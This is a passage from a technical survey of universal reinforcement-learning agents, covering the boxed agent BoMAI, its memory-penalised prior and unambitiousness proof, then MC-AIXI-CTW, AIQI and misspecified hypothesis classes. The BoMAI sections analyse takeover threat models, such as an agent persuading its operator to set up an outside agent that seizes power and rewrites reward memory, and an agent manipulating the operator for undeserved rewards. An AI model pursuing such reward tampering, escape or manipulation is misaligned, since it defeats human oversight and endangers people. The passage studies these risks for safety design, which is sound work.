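BoMAI prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types in observations and rewards. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends early and the remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, and it can't affect anything outside the room until the door opens. By then it has received all of that reward, so an agent that understood its situation would gain nothing from power outside the room.

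However, BoMAI has to learn what its situation is. It updates a posterior over hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues call world-models. At the start of each episode, it picks the single most probable hypothesis and plans as if it were true, rather than planning with a mixture of them all. That hypothesis determines the plan even if it is only slightly more probable than the next. A hypothesis with a thousandth of the weight has no influence, though it could change a close decision under a mixture.

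In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions in BoMAI's place. The probability of this is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, capped at 1. Because the prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, this probability approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's predictions converge to the truth for the actions it or the mentor would take, and that in the limit it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

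### Two hypotheses that agree on every observation

Accurate predictions of this kind are not enough for safety. One hypothesis, $\nu^*$, simulates the world until the operator enters a reward, then outputs that reward. Another, $\nu^\dagger$, simulates the world for a further year, then outputs the number the computer's memory holds for that step. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weight.

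These hypotheses give the agent very different motives. If $\nu^\dagger$ is the leading hypothesis, BoMAI's best plan may be to get the operator to set up another agent outside. That agent would have a year to gain power, reach the computer and write maximal rewards into its memory. Under $\nu^\dagger$, those are the rewards of the current episode, so BoMAI would expect the plan to give it maximal reward.

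$\nu^\dagger$ need not contain any planners, and it may never make a false prediction about anything the agent does. The harm comes from its predictions about actions the agent has not yet taken, as with the twins in Leike's dogmatic prior.

### The price of a memory cell

In the version published in 2020, each hypothesis is a program $k$ on a machine with two work tapes. One tape is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. During an episode it has to manage with the other, which has $\ell$ cells. The prior weight is

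$$w(\nu_{k,\ell}) \propto v_k\,\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $v_k$ is the program's own share of the weight, which Cohen and colleagues leave open. Each cell costs $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits, which is one bit if $\beta$ is a half and about ten if $\beta$ is a thousandth. This is much steeper than the charge for time under $S_{Kt}$, where doubling costs one bit. With $\beta = 1/2$, a program that goes from one million cells to two million pays a million bits. Time itself costs nothing.

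$\nu^\dagger$ is charged for the memory it uses to simulate the outside world because it needs that memory during the episode. A version of $\nu^*$ can leave the outside world frozen on the unlimited tape, simulate only the room during the episode, and bring the outside world up to date afterwards. $\nu^\dagger$ has to produce a reward before it reads the next action, and that reward depends on a year of events outside, so it must simulate those events mid-episode, on the tape where every cell is charged.

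Suppose the true environment $\mu$ needs $L$ cells. The lemma of Cohen and colleagues is that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the probability goes to 1 that from some episode on, BoMAI's leading hypothesis never uses more than $L$ cells. The reason lies in a standard fact about likelihood ratios. Pool all the hypotheses with more than $L$ cells into one average, $\rho$, with total weight $W$. While the truth generates the percepts, the ratio of $\rho$'s probability for the history to $\mu$'s starts at 1 and does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. A memory-heavy hypothesis can overtake the truth only if this ratio reaches $w(\mu)/W$. The chance of that is at most

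$$\frac{W}{w(\mu)} = \frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)\,v_\mu},$$

where $v_\mu$ is the share of the true program. The right side vanishes as $\beta$ does.

How small $\beta$ must be depends on facts the designer doesn't know. Suppose the true program has 1,000 bits, so that $v_\mu$ is about $2^{-1000}$, and the designer wants to keep the risk below one in a thousand. In the worst case, where a dangerous hypothesis needs just one cell more than the true program, the charge must be about 1,010 bits per cell. If every dangerous hypothesis needs at least 1,000 extra cells, about one bit per cell is enough.

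### From small hypotheses to an unambitious agent

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if its reward does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions affect. An agent that plans with a benign hypothesis expects no extra reward from influencing the outside world, which is what they mean by "unambitious". Their Space Requirements Assumption is, roughly, that any hypothesis that predicts accurately enough but isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does.

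The proof then has three steps. First, the predictions of BoMAI's leading hypothesis eventually become arbitrarily accurate for the actions BoMAI takes. Second, by the lemma, if $\beta$ is small enough, this hypothesis also uses no more memory than the true one, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Third, by the assumption, a hypothesis with both properties must be benign. So, from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign hypotheses.

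This is reassuring only if the room is really sealed. If signals could leave and affect the rewards within an episode, the true environment would itself give the agent a reason to influence the outside, and no prior that favours the truth could help. Cohen and colleagues describe a suitable room, with vacuum layers, concrete walls and a Faraday cage. Even then, "benign" covers only the outside world. BoMAI may still persuade the operator to give it undeserved rewards, and Wei Dai worried that the operator might leave with some persuasive and harmful idea. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely when the agent has no incentive to produce one.

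The proof relies heavily on this assumption, which is less obvious than it looks. The true environment must give the right answer for every possible action, but its rivals only have to be accurate for the actions that somebody takes. A rival could save memory by modelling the other actions carelessly, then use that memory to model the outside world roughly. A commenter on the forum post in which Cohen presented the agent, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), described a hypothesis of this sort for an earlier version that charged for time. It predicts accurately for the actions the mentor might take and for one other action, which it steers BoMAI towards. For the rest, it outputs zero reward without simulating anything. Cohen replied that if the choice of the favoured action depends on its effects outside, the assumption made at that time excluded the hypothesis. The reply is logically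 correct, but the commenter's example is a reason to doubt the assumption, and the same doubt applies when the charge is for memory.

### Evidence from ten control tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public list of programs that learn standard control tasks, as it stood on 3 September 2019. They tested a simpler claim, that a larger environment takes more memory to model. For each task, they considered the programs that scored above the median and used a neural network, and picked the one with the smallest memory, measured by the width of its widest hidden layer. They measured the size of the environment by the number of variables in the task's state. Ten tasks remained after they excluded those in which the program sees raw pixels and those with no qualifying program.

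| Task | Listed state variables | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Tasks with more variables tend to have wider programs, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the two columns. The number of variables is a much less reliable guide when comparing just two tasks. The program for Pendulum is narrower than the one for MountainCarContinuous, even though Pendulum has more variables. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of variables, but their programs differ fourfold in width.

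This is weak support for the assumption. The networks choose actions, and several come from methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn to act without modeling the environment. People picked the widths to get a good score, not to find the smallest network that would work. Most importantly, BoMAI's designers need a comparison between a room and the same room with an outside world added, and the walking-robot environment doesn't contain the pendulum environment. Cohen and colleagues propose comparing an environment with a larger one that strictly contains it as the next test. They had found no data for this comparison, and they explicitly don't claim to have settled the matter.

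### The versions that charged for time

Before 2020, BoMAI's prior penalized hypotheses for computing time, and $\ell$ was the number of computing steps a hypothesis could take per episode. To make $\nu^\dagger$ slower than $\nu^*$, the design included a drug that erased the operator's memory of the episode. Before leaving, he had to take it with a fixed probability. $\nu^\dagger$ depends on what happens during the following year, so it has to simulate that year under an assumption about whether the operator will remember anything. If the assumption is wrong, it has to simulate the year again. $\nu^*$ doesn't simulate anything after the episode until it has information about whether the operator took the drug, so it doesn't need to make that assumption.

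Guessing is hardest when the probability is one half. Cohen and colleagues estimated that even if $\nu^\dagger$ could somehow reuse 90 per cent of the work spent on a wrong guess, it would fall behind in every episode by 2.5 per cent of the computation needed between episodes. These delays add up, so $\nu^\dagger$ would eventually exceed any time limit that was only just enough for $\nu^*$.

The first form of this prior measured a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that writes it down, and ignored how long that program takes to run. Paul Christiano pointed out that a hypothesis could use this to avoid nearly all of the prior's penalty for computation time. Suppose that simulating the room takes $10^{15}$ steps and $\beta$ is 0.999. The penalty then divides the honest simulation's weight by about $e^{10^{12}}$. A rival hypothesis could instead use a lookup table of precomputed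 predictions for the first $N$ episodes, covering every possible sequence of actions. A short program can write that table, so the rival needs only a few extra bits. Christiano estimated that the penalty would have no effect until $N$ passed the Busy Beaver function's value at about a trillion, which no physical agent will ever reach. Cohen conceded the point and, in May 2019, switched to counting the states of the machine that runs the hypothesis, so that a huge table lowers a hypothesis's weight.

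That version still made awkward assumptions. One was that a wrong guess about the drug always wastes some computation. Commenters objected that a good simulation of the operator includes his thoughts about what he will do after leaving, so part of the work on a future that never happens might still help to predict him. Cohen replied that not all of that work could be useful, but he could not derive this from anything more basic. Another assumption, called "No Grue", was that a hypothesis gets less weight if it applies different rules to different times or actions. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about a colour that is green until some date and blue afterwards. The formal statement of this assumption relied on which rules a short English sentence can describe.

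The version published in February 2020 replaced all of this with the charge for memory, which needs no drug. In his notes to the post, Cohen calls both earlier assumptions obsolete. One can also check the new assumption against data, at least in principle.

### Before the limit

The theorem does not give a date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious, and BoMAI could cause a disaster before then. Cohen and colleagues address this early period with an argument they describe as hand-waving. They argue that the agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that the mentor can repeatedly teach it this during the episodes he controls. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there.

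This approach has a weakness in exactly the case of concern. Under $\nu^\dagger$, opening the door early is also followed by zeros, because the untampered memory holds zeros. The mentor's lessons therefore support both hypotheses equally.

The lemma gives more protection in this period than the theorem suggests. Its bound on likelihood ratios covers the agent's whole existence, so if $\beta$ is small enough, hypotheses with more memory than the truth will probably never lead. But the early leaders will be cruder and smaller than the truth. A crude hypothesis that routes the reward through a crude outside world can fit into fewer cells than an exact simulation of the room, and the Space Requirements Assumption only covers accurate hypotheses. Cohen expects BoMAI to surpass human performance while it still relies on rough models, in which case the agent will be very capable before the guarantee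 begins to apply.

In the discussion of the earlier version, Cohen considered letting the mentor control every episode until the danger has passed. This works for hypotheses that the prior eventually rejects. It doesn't work for inaccurate ones, because BoMAI must control some episodes before its predictions about its own actions can become accurate. Cohen offered the reassurance that during this period the agent, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it were confused. He couldn't think of a dangerous hypothesis that might plausibly lead then, but he added that this proves little, since it had taken him months to notice $\nu^\dagger$.

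### Setting β

If $\beta$ is too large, the charge per cell is too small, and the mistake can be permanent. Suppose the program for $\nu^\dagger$ were 1,000 bits shorter than the program for $\nu^*$ but needed 100 more cells. At one bit per cell, $\nu^\dagger$ would start 900 bits ahead, and no observation would reduce that lead.

If $\beta$ is too small, the agent is slow to learn. Suppose the true environment needs $10^{12}$ memory cells, the penalty is one bit per cell, and the main rival is a crude hypothesis that needs hardly any cells. The true hypothesis then starts about $10^{12}$ bits behind. If the crude hypothesis loses 1,000 bits more per episode, the true one takes a billion episodes to catch up, or about 114,000 years at one episode per hour. With the worst-case penalty of 1,010 bits per cell, it takes about a thousand times as long. Better approximations would overtake the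 crude hypothesis before then, so BoMAI could be useful much earlier, but the theorem's guarantee would not cover that period.

Dai and Cohen discussed this choice for the version that charged for time. Cohen's advice was to approach from below, starting with a $\beta$ so small that the agent is useless and raising it gradually. Dai replied that a designer would still need to know how wide the safe range is, because otherwise the next increase might overshoot it, and nobody can find the edge safely by trial and error. He also observed that no positive $\beta$ limits how accurate the agent eventually becomes, because the penalty stays fixed while the advantage of better predictions keeps growing. Cohen agreed about the long run. In his view the charge never has to outweigh accuracy. It has to outweigh differences in simplicity between hypotheses that are equally accurate, and a single $\beta$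 can do this for all of them. He sketched a procedure that raises a minimum amount of computation step by step, but did not work it out. (Dai also asked whether simulated planners could supply fast predictors of their own.)

### What the class must contain

The reward and safety guarantees both require the true environment to be in the class and the mentor's policy to be among those BoMAI considers. Penalizing hypotheses for memory use excludes very few environments. An environment stays in the class if a machine with access to random bits can simulate it using a fixed amount of memory during each episode, no matter how slowly the machine runs or how much memory it uses between episodes. The penalty would exclude an environment that needs ever more memory within an episode, but a sealed room of constant size should not.

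In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended journal version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) attribute BoMAI's extreme intractability to the assumption of such a large hypothesis class, because the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many rival worlds. They keep the penalty for memory use, compare it with the speed priors of Schmidhuber and of Filan and colleagues, and say that their safety result requires a limit on memory rather than time. The journal version also adds variants of BoMAI for other applications.

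BoMAI therefore loses generality mostly in the tasks it can do, because an operator must be able to judge its work without leaving the room. If he asks for a plan to cure a disease, BoMAI will look for the plan he finds most convincing, which is the best plan only to the extent that he can tell good plans from bad ones.

### Whether the theorem needs the penalty

Christiano made the more basic objection to the version with the drug that a theorem about the limit may not need any such device. The theorem already assumes that BoMAI gets through any number of episodes without irreversible damage. BoMAI would try to tamper only if its leading hypothesis predicted a better result from doing so than $\nu^*$ does. If the attempt fails, the hypothesis has wrongly predicted the result of an action the agent actually took, so it loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, after which the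 agent behaves well, whatever its prior.

Cohen replied that $\nu^\dagger$ need not lose any weight, because it agrees with $\nu^*$ about everything the agent does. Christiano answered that $\nu^\dagger$ then does no harm either. Cohen explained that he had wanted a proof in which the agent becomes safe without having to behave dangerously along the way. Without the device, the agent would learn by trying unsafe plans and seeing them fail. In his proof, the predictions about untried actions become benign without anybody testing them. Christiano accepted that this was a stronger aim but doubted that the drug achieved it, since many things other than the computer's memory could play the same role.

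Christiano seems right about the theorem as stated, and his objection also applies to the memory penalty, because the 2020 theorem is also only about late episodes. The theorem guarantees a benign hypothesis, which is more than the harmless behaviour his argument guarantees, but harmless behaviour is what people in the outside world need. The memory penalty comes closer than the drug did to Cohen's stronger aim. With a small enough $\beta$, hypotheses that use more memory than the true one probably never become the leading hypothesis, so the agent never has to attempt a takeover to learn that it fails. For inaccurate hypotheses that use little memory and are not benign, the proof still relies on the trial and error that Cohen wanted to avoid.

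## Using a small class that can be computed exactly

BoMAI and the speed priors keep nearly every computable environment in the class, and agents built on them are far beyond any real computer. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first approximation of AIXI to run on an ordinary workstation. It replaced general programs with a small class of hypotheses so regular that a short formula gives the exact weighted average over all of them. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses Monte-Carlo search to plan and context tree weighting, a method from data compression, to learn.

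### Prediction suffix trees

The agent writes its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of bits. Each hypothesis is a prediction suffix tree, which gives the probability of the next bit based on the most recent ones. Starting at the top of the tree, the agent follows the branch for the last bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the history 1110 ends in a 1 followed by a 0, which leads to a leaf holding 0.3. If the last bit is a 1, the same tree reaches a leaf after one step, so the number of bits used depends on the history.

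The hypothesis doesn't specify the numbers in the leaves. Each leaf counts the bits that have followed its context, and after $a$ zeros and $b$ ones it gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

A fresh leaf therefore starts at one half, moves to 0.75 after a single 1, and reaches about 0.95 after ten 1s in a row. Hypotheses differ only in the shape of the tree, which determines which situations the agent treats as alike.

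The prior favours small trees. Let $D$ be the greatest depth the designer allows. Describing a tree takes one bit per node, except that leaves at depth $D$ need no bit because they cannot branch. A tree with a $\Gamma$-bit description gets the weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, and these weights add up to 1.

### Averaging over every tree at once

There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and 677 of depth at most 4. By depth 10 their number has more than 180 digits, so running them one by one is hopeless. But the trees overlap heavily, and context tree weighting exploits this. It keeps a single full tree of depth $D$ with counts at every node, including the internal ones. Let $K_n$ be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits recorded at node $n$. The weighted probability $P_n$ is $K_n$ at depth $D$, and everywhere else

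$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2} K_n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{n0}\, P_{n1},$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two nodes below $n$. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers all those that branch there. The value at the top of the tree is the exact mixture.

With $D = 2$ and the history 1001, the first two bits serve only as context. The third bit, a 0, follows a 0 that follows a 1, so the method records it at the top, node 0 and node 01. The fourth bit, a 1, follows two 0s, so the method records it at the top, node 0 and node 00.

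| Node | Bits recorded | $K_n$ | $P_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 and 11 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Top | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 3/16 × 1 = 5/32 |

The 1/8 is the probability 1/2 of a first 0 times the probability 1/4 of a 1 after a single 0. There are only five trees, so one can check the result by summing over them directly.

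| Tree | Prior weight | Probability of the two bits | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 | 0.4 |
| Looks at the last bit | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.1 |
| Looks at a second bit only after a 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.1 |
| Looks at a second bit only after a 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 | 0.2 |
| Always looks at two bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 10/64, or 5/32, as before. To predict the next bit, the method appends a 1 to the sequence and recalculates the value at the top, which becomes 5/64. Dividing this by 5/32 gives a probability of one half that the next bit is a 1. Only the top, node 1 and node 10 change. In general, each new bit changes $D + 1$ nodes, so with $D = 96$ the method updates 97 nodes to average over a number of trees that has about $10^{28}$ digits. In the cut-off mixture, by comparison, one extra bit of program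 length doubles the work.

The log-loss guarantee is also good if some tree in the class has the right shape. The extra loss is then at most the tree's description length plus, for each leaf, one bit and about half the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits recorded there. For a tree with 100 leaves, the extra loss would be at most about 960 bits over a million predictions, most of it from learning the probabilities.

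### From predicting to acting

An agent doesn't need to predict its own actions, so MC-AIXI-CTW uses the action bits as context and never counts them in the leaves. It also keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept, which lets it treat the third bit of a reward differently from the first bit of an observation. For noughts and crosses, where a percept takes 21 bits, it runs 21 trees.

Planning is still approximate. For each decision, the agent samples a few hundred to many thousand possible futures from its mixture, each between 2 and 12 steps long in the experiments. It tries actions more often if they did well in earlier samples, and afterwards it undoes the changes that the sampled percepts made to its counts. As the number of samples grows, its estimates of each action's value converge to those of a full search over the same number of steps. That horizon is usually too short for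 the agent to see the benefit of gathering information, so Veness and colleagues also made it take random actions, less often as it learned.

### The experiments of 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems, mostly small standard ones, without telling it the rules. In the tiger problem, the agent faces two doors. It gains 10 points if it opens the one hiding gold and loses 100 if it opens the one hiding a tiger. It loses 1 point each time it listens, but listening identifies the right door 85 per cent of the time. In the 4×4 grid, every square looks the same, so the agent must infer its position from the moves it has already tried. For the eight problems with a known solution, the next table lists what the agent needed to perform at or near the optimum, and its average reward.

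| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
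| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Two of these scores are easy to compare with the optimum. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round (about 0.056) on average against a perfect opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper once for a certain win. The scissors phase lasts three rounds on average and breaks even, so the strategy averages one point every four rounds, or 0.25 per round, which matches the agent's score. An earlier conference paper by Veness, Ng, Hutter and Silver, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), scaled its scores to the optimum and reported that the agent reached it on all six problems where the optimum was known.

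Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree, which grows a single tree using statistical tests, and Active-LZ, which predicts with a compression method of the kind used in zip files. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem they were run on. Active-LZ is proven to become optimal eventually in environments with a fixed memory length, but on rock-paper-scissors it was still below the optimum after $10^8$ cycles. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days. No reference version of U-Tree was public, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own. They tuned it for each problem, so the comparison seems reasonably fair.

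Careful planning mattered on only some of the problems. Replacing the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only first actions and plays randomly after that lowered the score on the extended tiger problem from 3.97 to −0.97, but barely changed the scores on most of the other problems.

The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only the walls around it, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a few other signals. The game has about $10^{60}$ states and no known optimum. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view.

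### What a tree cannot express

Those corridors suggest that the class lacks a long enough memory. In Pacman, one cycle takes 26 bits, so a tree that uses the last 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles. After walking five steps down an empty corridor, the agent has no record of what was at the entrance. Veness and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it follows from their settings. Raising $D$ increases computing time only proportionally, but the agent also needs enough experience to fill the new leaves.

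Trees are also bad at representing general rules. Suppose each observation consists of 20 coin flips, followed by a bit that is 1 if the number of heads is even. A program can express this rule in one line, but a tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,048,576 patterns of flips, and it can only guess for a pattern it hasn't seen. Something similar may explain why noughts and crosses took half a million cycles. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, the agent's main difficulty was learning not to play on a filled square. A tree can't express that rule once for all nine squares.

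Veness and colleagues accept that the agent will perform poorly wherever no tree of bounded depth predicts well, and that it could not realistically handle images or sound. Removing the depth limit makes the worst-case time per bit grow with the length of the history. They also considered three larger classes from the compression literature, for which exact prediction takes time exponential in $D$.

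They also suggested letting the tree branch on any yes-or-no question about the history instead of on recent bits. The weighting formula works as before. If one of the questions is "Is the number of heads even?", a tree with two leaves captures the coin-flip rule. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, with the questions written in a formal logic. Because a large stock of questions makes the tree too deep, a preliminary step tests random subsets of them on data and keeps the questions that help to predict rewards. The mixture is exact only for the questions that are kept, so a question that becomes useful later may already have been discarded. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large networks of contacts, a much larger problem than a four-square maze. They still consider it an open problem whether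 anyone can construct a good practical approximation of AIXI.

A designer who fixes the questions in advance may leave out the ones that matter, and more data won't correct this. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addresses this by letting a human operator add new models while the agent runs. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, keeps an exact mixture over the changing set of models and adjusts the prior weights over time. It has performance guarantees and was again tested on epidemic control. Its generality depends partly on whether the operator notices what is missing.

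### Two classes in the same gridworld

Two hypothesis classes that both suit an environment can still make an agent behave differently in it. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) wrote universal agents that run in a web browser and compared two classes in one maze on a 10×10 grid. One square has a dispenser that gives a reward 75 per cent of the time. The first class contains one hypothesis for each square where the dispenser could be, so it has at most 100 members. With the second class, the agent learns about each square separately.

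With the first class, the agent searches the maze until it finds the dispenser and then stays there. Since every hypothesis has exactly one dispenser, finding it rules out all the other squares. With the second class, the agent keeps exploring after it has found the dispenser, because it learns nothing about the other squares from finding a dispenser on one, and its prior gives each unvisited square a high probability of having one too. It explores more of the maze than it does with the first class and earns less reward on average.

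The first agent does better because its designer built a true fact about the maze into its hypothesis class. If the maze had a second dispenser that gave rewards more often, the first agent would have no hypothesis that could represent both dispensers, while the second agent might well find the new one.

### Predicting returns instead of environments

All these agents predict percepts and then plan. Most practical reinforcement learning instead estimates how much reward each action will lead to, without modeling the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the Bayesian mixture to this approach. Each hypothesis in its agent, AIQI, takes the history and a possible next action and gives probabilities for the return. The return is the total reward over the next $H$ steps, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI rounds returns to one of $M$ levels, averages its hypotheses'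 predictions, and takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small fixed probability, it acts at random instead.

The agent can't check a predicted return until $H$ steps later, when it knows the actual return. Kim and Lee therefore use $N$ separate mixtures in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. By the time a mixture predicts again, the return it last predicted is known.

They prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Earlier work showed that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can match this guarantee for small $\varepsilon$. The best possible return here means the best still achievable from the agent's present situation. If a random action ruins AIQI's prospects, it can still satisfy the theorem by getting close to the best return that remains achievable.

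The theorem requires the class to contain the true predictor of AIQI's own returns. This condition is circular because those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the class. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The theorem also requires demanding settings, such as returns over 66 steps, at least 1,000 levels and 104 separate mixtures when each reward counts for 0.9 times the one before it and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

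AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from somebody else's behaviour. Suppose a task gives 1 point if the agent takes action A at every step, 0 if it starts with A but later deviates, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. If the history comes from someone who started with A and kept taking it only 15 per cent of the time, AIQI learns that A is worth 0.15 and avoids it. Kim and Lee use a similar example to prove that AIQI can fail to find the best policy from such a history even when another agent could. AIXI has a guarantee for these cases.

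Kim and Lee's runnable version uses context trees to predict returns. On rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time because it doesn't have to search. However, MC-AIXI-CTW ran for only 10,000 cycles, compared with the 5 million it had needed for Kuhn poker in 2010, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW reaches the optimum with far more computation. Their theorem doesn't cover the runnable version, which uses between 2 and 12 mixtures and at most 13 levels.

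### Room for a planner

Veness and colleagues do not discuss manipulative hypotheses, so what follows is an inference from how their trees work. A tree follows at most $D$ branches to make a prediction, so it cannot simulate a host universe, which takes an enormous number of computing steps. Its predictions are smoothed frequencies of what the agent has seen, and in a new context a leaf gives each bit a probability of one half. No tree can therefore predict accurately for a million steps and then make a confident false prediction that the agent's observations don't support. Restricting the hypotheses doesn't prevent others in the environment from fooling the agent. For example, the rock-paper-scissors opponent could repeat rock for 10,000 rounds and then stop.

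Letting trees branch on arbitrary questions weakens this protection. Suppose one question is whether a certain program prints a 1 next, and the program has matched the agent's percepts a thousand times. The leaf for "yes" then gives a 1 a probability of over 99.9 per cent, and the agent will trust whatever the program prints next. If the program simulates planners, they again control the agent's predictions. The step that selects useful questions would not remove this question, because it predicts well until the planners deviate. A hand-written list of questions about epidemics is unlikely to contain such a program, but an automatic search through a rich language might find one.

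Predicting returns instead of percepts, as AIQI does, is no safer if the class contains all computable predictors, since a planner can print a false return as easily as a false percept. AIQI's constant random exploration does help against false predictions about untried actions, like those of the twins in Leike's dogmatic prior. The agent eventually tries every action and can correct these predictions, but that includes trying the dangerous actions.

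A designer could also keep the trees and add a few general programs. Veness and colleagues point out that a weighted average of two mixtures is a mixture over both classes. Giving a mixture over programs a thousandth of the weight would leave the trees with almost all of it. But a low weight only penalizes the programs. In a world with long memory or general rules, programs that capture these features would soon overcome the penalty, whether or not they are manipulative.

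## What happens when the true environment is left out

A mixture of context trees never contains the true environment when that environment runs on a program, and every class that a computer can handle similarly leaves out some environments. The resulting loss depends on how closely some remaining hypothesis matches the missing one. It can be a one-time loss of a few bits or a loss that grows with every step.

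### The price of a near miss

The guarantee on log loss holds relative to every hypothesis $\nu$ in the class, true or not. Sterkenburg proves that on any sequence the mixture's extra loss is at most $-\log_2 w(\nu)$ bits. Now let an environment $\mu$ outside the class generate the percepts. Averaging over what $\mu$ might produce, and comparing with a predictor that knows $\mu$, gives

$$\text{expected extra loss after } n \text{ steps} \;\le\; D_n(\mu \,\|\, \nu) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}, \qquad D_n(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2 \frac{\mu(e_{1:n})}{\nu(e_{1:n})}\right].$$

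The first term is the divergence of the true environment $\mu$ from $\nu$, which is the expected number of bits lost by predicting with $\nu$ instead of $\mu$. The second is the penalty the prior assigns to $\nu$. The inequality holds for every $\nu$ in the class, so the hypothesis with the smallest sum of the two terms gives the tightest bound.

The divergence is a sum of one term per step, and the bound stays constant only if those terms shrink fast enough. For example, the best hypothesis in the class might be a fair coin when the true coin is slightly biased.

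| True chance of heads on toss $t$ | Divergence after a million tosses | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| $1/2 + 1/(2t)$ | 1.5 bits | Almost none |
| $1/2 + 1/(2\sqrt{t})$ | 11 bits | Logarithmic |
| 0.6 on every toss | 29,000 bits | 0.029 bits per toss |

In the second case, the total keeps rising but the average loss per toss goes to zero. In the third, it never does.

A class with many hypotheses can do better, because the agent can move to closer ones as evidence accumulates. Take a coin whose bias is close to one half but has infinitely many binary digits, and a class that contains every bias with finitely many. Some hypothesis with ten digits is within 0.0005 of the truth. Over a million tosses, its total divergence is at most 0.7 bits, and encoding its digits takes about 10 bits. Over a billion tosses, 15 digits keep the divergence about as low. The bound therefore rises by only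 about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. A limit on program length caps the number of digits, so the agent eventually runs out of closer hypotheses. The loss then grows with every toss, but with a cap of ten digits it grows by less than a millionth of a bit per toss, which hardly any application would notice.

The bound is useless if every hypothesis gives probability zero to something that can happen, since the divergence is then infinite. A designer can prevent this by adding a hypothesis that treats everything as coin flips.

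Misspecification can also make the agent certain of something false. Suppose the true coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the class contains only a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The fair coin's divergence from the true coin is smaller by 0.42 bits per toss. After a thousand tosses, the agent gives the fair coin odds of about $2^{420}$ to 1, even though about 600 tosses landed heads. Updating compares hypotheses only with each other, so high confidence in one of them is no evidence that it is true.

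### A simple sequence that the agent cannot learn

For any computable agent, Putnam's diagonal argument produces a program whose output the agent never learns to predict. In the version in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), the program prints 0 whenever the agent gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and prints 1 otherwise, so the agent's log loss is at least one bit at every step.

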